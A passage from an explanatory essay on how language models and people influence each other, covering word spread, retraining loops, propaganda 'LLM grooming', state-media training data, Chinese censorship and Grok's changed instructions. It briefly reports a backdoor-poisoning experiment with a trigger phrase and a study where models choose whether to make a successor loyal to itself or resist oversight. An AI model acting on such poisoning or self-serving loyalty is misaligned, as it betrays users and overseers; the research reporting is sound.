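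A downward turn at a version switch would support the loop if the new version had learned from recent users, which Qiu and colleagues assume but don't show. A new version may also be better at programming or refuse more requests, and either change could alter what people ask about. Their questions are also only indirect evidence of their beliefs, since someone may ask about the same political issue every week while changing their mind about it. Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as early-stage and say they aren't certain why the downward turns occurred.

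### Model vocabulary in speech and news

Researchers have traced word choice further round the loop than any belief. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues have extended their 2024 study, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, to podcasts published up to April 2026. They searched 737,083 hours of conversation for words that ChatGPT favours. To exclude podcasters reading from scripts, they trained a program to recognise spontaneous speech from features such as hesitations and repetitions. The program was right about 90% of the time.

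The researchers estimated how often people would have said each word without ChatGPT by combining usage data for other words that had followed the same path before its release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in about 44% more episodes than expected between 13 and 18 months after the release. In education and business podcasts it appeared in nearly a third more, but its use did not rise in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. When they repeated the analysis with false release dates before the real one, they found almost no change.

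In one experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two names for an object, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 of them had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment took place in a single session, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

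The podcasters' use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell below the expected level, by 15% in science and technology podcasts. By then people had started to treat the word as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained common in podcasts. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) found a similar pattern in the abstracts of scientific preprints. "Delve" became rarer soon after people pointed it out in early 2024, while the less conspicuous "significant" kept rising.

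So people can correct the loop when they notice its effects. They are more likely to notice an unusual word than a slight rise in the use of a common one, and a change in how often people recommend coffee grounds would be even harder to spot.

In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) gave GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences in each language and compared its endings with the journalists' own. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the journalists'. Verbs with a similar meaning were among the words the model favoured in 24 languages.

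Juzek then took the 20 words the model overused most in each language and counted them in news from before and after ChatGPT's release. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. Their frequency rose by 15.1% on average, while that of comparison words fell by 4.5%. Romanian had the largest rise, at 89%, and Persian the largest fall, at 33%.

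As with the Pew Research Center's word count, some of the rise may come from pasted-in AI text. The mix of news sites in the data also changed, and Juzek could not correct for that. In the ten languages with data back to 2012, some of the words were already slowly becoming more common before ChatGPT, so models may have strengthened existing trends.

Neither the podcasts nor the news articles show a later model learning a word from people who had learned it from an earlier one. OpenAI's newer models used "delve" less even though people had been using it more, so how the company trained them probably mattered more than people's growing use of the word.

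### The way back into the model

A few experiments test whether changes in people, or in what others write about them, would affect the next model. *Social Priors* (2026) describes training models on documents that portrayed AI users differently, while the tasks and settings stayed the same. The portrayals changed how much the models trusted and cooperated with others, including kinds of people the documents never mentioned. Published reports about how people use AI could therefore affect how later models treat people, although the documents in this experiment were artificial.

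People may also act differently when they know a model is learning from them. Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* describes an experiment with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing if they reject it. People who thought their choices would train an AI rejected unfair offers more often, even though it cost them money, because they wanted to teach it fairness. They kept doing so later, when no AI was involved. Training data may therefore record how people want a model to behave as well as how they behave.

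*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to observing a complete loop. It used ratings collected in 2023, when 1,500 people in 75 countries rated answers from 21 models, to train new versions of a small Llama model. Two years after the original ratings, 530 of the same people talked to the models without being told which was which. They preferred the new versions to the original, which shows that training on their ratings had produced answers they liked better. Adapting a version to each person's own ratings added little benefit over training on everyone's ratings together.

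The new versions were also wordier, more sycophantic and did more to build a relationship with the user. But Kirk and colleagues stopped after one pass through the loop. They didn't test whether talking to the new versions changed what people wanted, or train another model on the ratings from the second round. They also had GPT-4o play each participant. These simulated users ranked the models in roughly the same order as the real participants did, but they discussed different topics and resembled each other much more.

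### When writers and models change together

Without such a study, researchers have used mathematics to work out what several turns of the loop might do. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, assume that each writer has a preferred style *r*, and that conformity, λ, sets how far they move towards the style *q* of the model they use. They eventually write in the style

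(1 − λ) × *r* + λ × *q*.

Suppose one gardener writes 20% short sentences on their own and another writes 60%. Both have a λ of 0.5, and their chatbot starts at 80% short sentences. The outcome depends on whether the developer retrains the chatbot.

| Chatbot | First gardener | Second gardener | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Never retrained | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| Retrained on both gardeners | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
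| Personalised, with two-thirds of each update from its own user | 25% | 55% | 30 points |

In this model, using the chatbot halves the gap between the gardeners. Closing the loop by retraining the chatbot doesn't reduce the gap any further, and only moves the shared style back towards the gardeners' own average. Personalisation preserves more of their differences.

That result depends on everyone conforming equally. If the first gardener's λ is 0.9 and the second's stays at 0.5, the retrained chatbot settles at 53%, much closer to the second gardener's preference. The people who resist the chatbot most have the most influence on it, because their writing keeps moving it back towards their own style. In simulations with 100 writers who differed in conformity, retraining the chatbot also reduced variety more than keeping it fixed did.

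Thejaswi and colleagues assume that retraining reproduces a weighted average of people's styles. Real models often exaggerate whatever is most common, which could push the shared style further in one direction with each round. The researchers also did not fit their model to data on real writers, which they suggest doing by following writers over time.

### Why clean data can't make people independent again

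Filtering out machine-written pages doesn't remove the influence that earlier models had on the people who wrote the rest. Yakura and colleagues conclude from the podcasts that human language is no longer an independent reference point for training. Besides affecting style, shared influence makes agreement weaker evidence, as in the earlier example of gardeners who copied one another's vote.

If the errors of any two people have a correlation of *c*, then *n* opinions tell you as much as

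*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 gardeners' posts are worth about nine independent posts, and even a million are worth no more than ten.

An archive from before ChatGPT doesn't show what people would think today without AI. Asking people who never use chatbots doesn't show this either, because they probably differ from users in other ways, and they hear from people who do use chatbots. Yakura and colleagues illustrate this indirect influence with a simple network simulation, in which one well-connected source spreads a word to people who have no direct contact with it.

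Old data can keep the system stable, as it does in Wei and colleagues' model of changing tastes. In that model, users' tastes still end up matching the generator's average output, whatever they liked before. The old data prevents a runaway loop, but it doesn't show what those users would have preferred on their own.

A gardener who counts the slugs still produces independent evidence, even if the idea for the test came from a chatbot. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno also expect the influence to vary. Different models, varied prompts, personalisation and distrust could weaken it. Someone who has picked up the word "delve" from ChatGPT may still judge slug remedies for themselves.

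### A trial that could settle the question

To test the loop, researchers would need to control whether a model's influence feeds back into that model. They could randomly assign whole communities, such as allotment societies, to four conditions.

| Communities | Their chatbot |
|---|---|
| Closed loop | Retrained each round on the community's own writing |
| Outside data | Retrained at the same times on as much writing from communities without a chatbot |
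| One-way | Never retrained |
| Unaided | None |

The most important comparison is between the first two. Both would get new versions on the same dates, which deals with the main weakness of the WildChat analysis. They would differ in whether the new text came from people the chatbot had already influenced.

The researchers could start half of the chatbots with a slight preference for coffee grounds and half with a slight preference for crushed eggshells. If the loop amplifies such differences, the communities' opinions should drift further apart under the closed loop than with outside data. Several rounds would be necessary because, after one round, a gap that grows by 10% per round would be hard to tell from one that shrinks by 10%. After five rounds, the first would be about 1.6 times its original size and the second about 0.6 times.

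Growing differences would not prove lock-in, so the researchers could end the study by giving every community the results of a careful slug trial that contradicted its chatbot's tip. If the closed-loop communities had locked in, they would change their minds less than the others. The researchers would have to use only harmless tips and tell participants afterwards what they had done.

Each community would count roughly as one observation, because its members influence one another. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two conditions, researchers would need about 64 communities in each, or 256 in all.

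Parts of such a trial already exist. Kirk and colleagues have shown that researchers can train models on people's ratings and bring many of the same people back years later. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes chains in which people and AI agents take turns planning, writing, reviewing and revising a text, with software that coordinates hundreds of participants. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies run randomised trials on their own chatbots and outside researchers use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

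A trial like this would test the faster routes, in which a developer trains on conversations or ratings. The slower route, through the web, is harder to test because there is no copy of the web without chatbots to compare it with. A developer could train one model with web text published since 2022 and another without it, then assign users to them at random. But the second model would also lack information about recent events, so any difference between the two groups of users might come from that instead.

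## Who can steer what the models say to everyone

In such a trial, researchers would decide which chatbots start out preferring coffee grounds. Companies and governments make similar decisions about the chatbots that a billion people use, and outsiders try to influence what those chatbots say. A maker of slug pellets could fill the web with pages that praise pellets. A government could forbid chatbots to criticise pellets, and a chatbot's owner could add a sentence favouring them to its hidden instructions.

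People will want to know who edits a model if they see it as a memory, who sets its terms if they see it as an agreement, and whose aims it serves if they see it as an agent. In Verfassungsblog's *The Memory Machine* (2025), Taha Yasseri contrasts Wikipedia, where editors settle disputes publicly, with models whose owners keep the training data secret. Anyone who floods the web with copies of a claim is relying on what Yasseri calls an "illusion of consensus", in which repetition is mistaken for independent support.

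### Publishing for crawlers

The best-known attempt is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of pieces of propaganda. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from a research lab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, concludes that the network is almost certainly meant to influence language models. Researchers call this "LLM grooming", and it can work through live search or training data.

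In March 2025, the company NewsGuard reported that chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* put 13 questions to four chatbots, several times each and from two countries, and found that only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 8% of the answers, and most of those called the claim unverified or disputed. The paper criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

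All 34 answers that cited a Pravda site were responses to narrow questions about details that mainstream media hadn't covered. The researchers call such a gap a data void, and they attribute the citations more to a shortage of reliable pages than to manipulation. But a propagandist can create a data void by inventing an event, such as the capture of a village, because reputable outlets won't have reported it.

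GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested this on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly mention. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says it had not. Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral Large, a French model, gave eight answers to the question, ranging from "no evidence" to a plain yes. Across all the questions, both models repeated the claims in about 70% of answers. Claude presented 28% of the repeated claims as true, or about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral presented 48% as true, or about 34% of all its answers.

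The think tank Demos tested how five models responded to claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. About one in six of the 3,000 answers supported or amplified the claims, while 52% rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). The largest test is Greene and Shapiro's *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026). It put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers, according to the same researchers' *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026).

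| Test | Questions about | Answers supporting the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GDI | Kremlin claims without mainstream coverage | 20% (Claude), 34% (Mistral) |
| Demos | One sanctioned outlet's claims | About 17% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin narratives about Ukraine | Under 10% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 13 claims, most of them obscure | 5% |

The obscurity of the questions can't explain the whole range of results, because most questions in the last test were obscure too. The tests also used different models and counted support differently. Greene and Shapiro's result is the best guide to what most users see, because they also asked ordinary questions about Ukraine, and the rate was even lower for those.

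Covert sites may also matter less than official ones. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 election. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of these citations, and most of the rest went to Russian state media and institutions that operate openly. The researchers work for a NATO-accredited centre, which has no obvious reason to play down a covert Russian campaign. They found most answers factual, but the assistants rarely told readers that a source belonged to a state.

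The wording of a question also affects the answer. ISD, another think tank, found Russian state sources in almost a fifth of chatbot answers about the war, and more often when the question favoured Russia.

### From the archive into the weights

Propaganda lasts longer in a model's weights than in search results. DFRLab found 37 articles from the Pravda network's English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Each Common Crawl release has about two billion pages, so even if one release held all 40,000 articles, they would be only one page in 50,000.

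A tiny share might still matter on subjects that few other people write about. DFRLab cites an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise models with up to 13 billion parameters. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase that hardly appeared elsewhere in the training data. By contrast, someone who wants to change a model's answers about Ukraine has to compete with many other pages.

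DFRLab also gave the opening sentences of older propaganda articles to Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained before most of the Pravda pages existed. The model completed an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, almost word for word. It could not complete articles from another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from that operation's site. The design of a Chinese operation's sites accidentally kept their text out of Common Crawl, which saved empty pages instead. Completing an article in this test does not show that a model would repeat the article's claims to someone who asks about Ukraine.

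Propaganda can also reach models through sites that developers trust. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in Wikipedia articles, including some in small languages such as Bashkir and Tatar. Businesses also try to influence where models get their information. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU sanctioned outlet* (2026) describes a growing industry for this, called generative engine optimisation.

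Blocking known sites may not stop a model from agreeing with their claims. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 out of 34 to one. But Claude agreed with the sites' claims about as often as before, perhaps because other sites had repeated them. Companies could find new sites sooner by sharing what they detect, which an EU official has urged them to do, according to MLex's *Cooperate to detect 'LLM grooming,' EU official tells AI companies*.

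### State media in the training data

Governments can reach models by publishing openly, without a covert network. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched a large public collection of filtered Common Crawl text and found 118 million articles from state media. They separated government-controlled outlets from editorially independent broadcasters, such as the BBC. The controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025.

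The change reflects a loss of independent outlets more than a growth in propaganda. State media's share of all English pages fell from 0.36% to 0.19% over the same period. Multiplying these figures shows that government-controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14% of all pages to 0.18%, while independent ones shrank from 0.22% to 0.01%. Li and colleagues attribute the recent part of this change to independent publishers opting out of crawling. When a broadcaster blocks crawlers to protect its work, government-controlled news therefore becomes a larger part of what remains.

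In some smaller languages, state media publish a substantial share of web pages, such as 17.8% in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian. More than half of those pages come from state-controlled outlets, which include American government broadcasters as well as Chinese and Belarusian ones.

Li and colleagues tested whether such articles change answers by giving articles from a country's state media to four 2024 models and asking them who owned disputed territories such as Crimea. The answers shifted towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners. When the models got articles from every country claiming a territory, their answers became more consistent across languages but agreed less often with Wikipedia. Li and colleagues also cite Waight and colleagues, who found that further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable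 to the Chinese government.

Developers can filter this material out. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering out Russian state propaganda, and argues that Russian-language text needs special treatment because Russian law suppresses opposing views. A model trained on such text would learn that the official view is the most common one, when the alternatives are missing because people can't safely publish them.

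### Rules for domestic models

China also regulates the output of AI models. Rules from 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before offering a public service. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested nine models on 145 questions about Chinese politics, asking each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused to answer about 36% of the time, and the other three Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time. The five models from elsewhere refused at most 2.8% of the time. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist.

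Censored training text alone probably doesn't explain these gaps, because refusals should then be much less common when the same questions are asked in English. Refusals did fall in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and other models. A general lack of skill can't explain the refusals either, since Chinese models came much closer to the others on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before the rules took effect, though its academic origins may explain part of its record. Pan and Xu stress that their comparison can't prove the rules caused the refusals.

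Newer models show the same pattern. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) used 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, including that the military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless claims and 18% of those involving the critical claims. For Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the compliance rate was 64 percentage points lower for the critical claims than for the harmless ones, and Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of 200 prompts. The gap was under 10 points for ten of the 19 models tested.

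When a model refuses to answer, users at least know that something is missing, but they may not notice when an answer is slanted. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) describes two reports that found Chinese models promoting pro-Beijing narratives. Earlier reports had mostly found that the models refused to discuss subjects like Tiananmen.

Models' answers can also depend on the language of the question. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that an earlier Kimi model's answers matched about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. A test in the Kyiv Independent found a sharper contrast in Alice, the assistant from the Russian company Yandex. Alice endorsed Kremlin propaganda 86% of the time in Russian and refused to answer 86% of the time in English. The test covered only seven facts about the war, so 86% is six of them.

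Developers around the world build on Chinese models, and reports conflict on whether the resulting models keep the censorship. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps and a model distilled from it that acknowledged the evidence. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers consistently struggled to remove official guidance from Chinese models they built on. Users may not know which model a chatbot runs on, so a label naming the base model would help them judge its answers.

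Censorship can also hurt the government that orders it. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Farrell and Shalizi warn that officials who rely on censored models may miss problems that don't fit the official ideology. They cite Maoist China, where provincial statistics exaggerated harvests, so the central authorities took grain that people needed to survive.

### Grok's changing instructions

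A chatbot's owner can steer it faster than a government can, by changing its hidden instructions. The best-documented cases involve Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee, and the company removed the instruction.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and began publishing the instructions. In early July, the published instructions included one not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler in public posts. xAI apologised and said that an update, live for about 16 hours, had made Grok echo users' posts, including extremist ones.

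The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions under successive versions of its instructions. By 11 July, the answers to more than half had moved to the right. But the changes did not make Grok consistently favor Republicans. In Renault and colleagues' study of that year's fact-checks, Grok still rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often than Democrats'.

An owner can also influence a model without instructing it. Grok 4, which xAI released that July, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a contentious question. xAI explained that the model had inferred it should find out what its maker thought, and changed the model's instructions to stop the searches.

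Because xAI published the chatbot's instructions, outsiders could read the line about politically incorrect claims and notice when the company removed it. But they can't confirm that the chatbot uses the published version, and the instructions don't show what xAI rewarded in training, so someone also has to check how the chatbot behaves.

### An encyclopaedia written by Grok

In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopaedia with about 885,000 articles, written by Grok or adapted from Wikipedia. Readers can suggest corrections, but Grok decides whether to make them. Wikipedia's editors also make mistakes and have biases, but anyone can see who changed an article and argue with them about it.

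Grokipedia gives its owner a way to reach people who use other companies' chatbots. In January 2026, the Guardian reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had cited Grokipedia nine times in a test of more than a dozen questions. That test is too small to show how often ordinary answers depend on Grokipedia. If they often do, someone who asks ChatGPT to check a claim by Grok could get Grok's text back as confirmation. Labeling the source as AI-written would warn readers, and developers could leave such pages out of search results and training data.

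### Stories about AI misbehaving

People can also steer later models without meaning to. Training data contains a lot of writing about AI, from science fiction to safety research, and much of it describes systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. A model asked to continue text as "an AI assistant" might draw on those descriptions.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch. The first learned from ordinary web text, and the second from text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two had synthetic documents about AI systems added, making up about 1% of the training data. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. Each model chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of situations, such as whether to make its successor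 loyal to its developers or to itself. The table gives the share of bad choices.

| Training data | Situations like those in the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to situations the documents didn't cover. The bad examples raised bad choices by only six percentage points, and only in the situations they covered. With two options each time, random answers would score 50%, and the model trained on bad examples scored close to that. Removing discussion of AI helped, but the filter also took out neutral writing, so removing stories of misbehaviour may not account for all of the improvement.

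Tice and colleagues then gave all four versions the same further training, including safety examples. When they also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on ordinary text still made bad choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version with good examples. The version with bad examples did better than the ordinary one, possibly because behaviour that appears clearly in a model's training text is easier to train away.

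These results give researchers little reason to stop writing about dangerous AI. Adding good examples worked better than removing the discussion. Developers can add them late in pre-training, and doing so lowered scores on standard tests of ability by at most four percentage points. However, the models were small, and they chose between written options instead of carrying out tasks. The method also gives developers another way, invisible to users, to shape a model's character.

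### Independent audits and competing models

An outside auditor can detect many of these influences without knowing their cause, by asking a chatbot the same questions before and after a change. If an owner's new instruction raises the share of answers recommending slug pellets from 10% to 20%, the auditor needs roughly 200 independent answers from before the change and 200 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the auditor needs about 2,300 from each period. A test just large enough to catch a crude intervention can therefore miss a subtle one, which is why Greene and Shapiro automated their tests.

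Auditors also have to choose the questions and languages. Greene, Shapiro and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested chatbots on how, when and where to vote in the 2026 American elections. Every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish than in English. An audit in English alone would have missed this, along with most of what Latvia's Russian speakers see. Much of the existing work comes from governments or alliances testing their rivals' influence, so it covers propaganda from Moscow and Beijing more thoroughly than pressure from Western governments or owners. Yasseri wants the law to require regular checks for bias and give people a way to contest errors, and argued in 2025 that the EU's AI Act did neither.

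Competition gives users their own check, provided the models differ. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* found that models' judgements of political figures vary with the region the models come from, and points to differences in training data, supported languages and moderation. No company did best on everything in Greene and Shapiro's tests: Gemini did not cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with Kremlin positions. But people may choose the chatbot that shares their opinions, as Republicans seem to do with Grok, in which case competition rewards companies for slanting their models.

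A gardener who asks both ChatGPT and DeepSeek about slug pellets has some protection against either company's hidden instructions. Asking both doesn't help much against a pellet maker whose pages both chatbots find, unless the chatbots name their sources and the gardener checks who published them.
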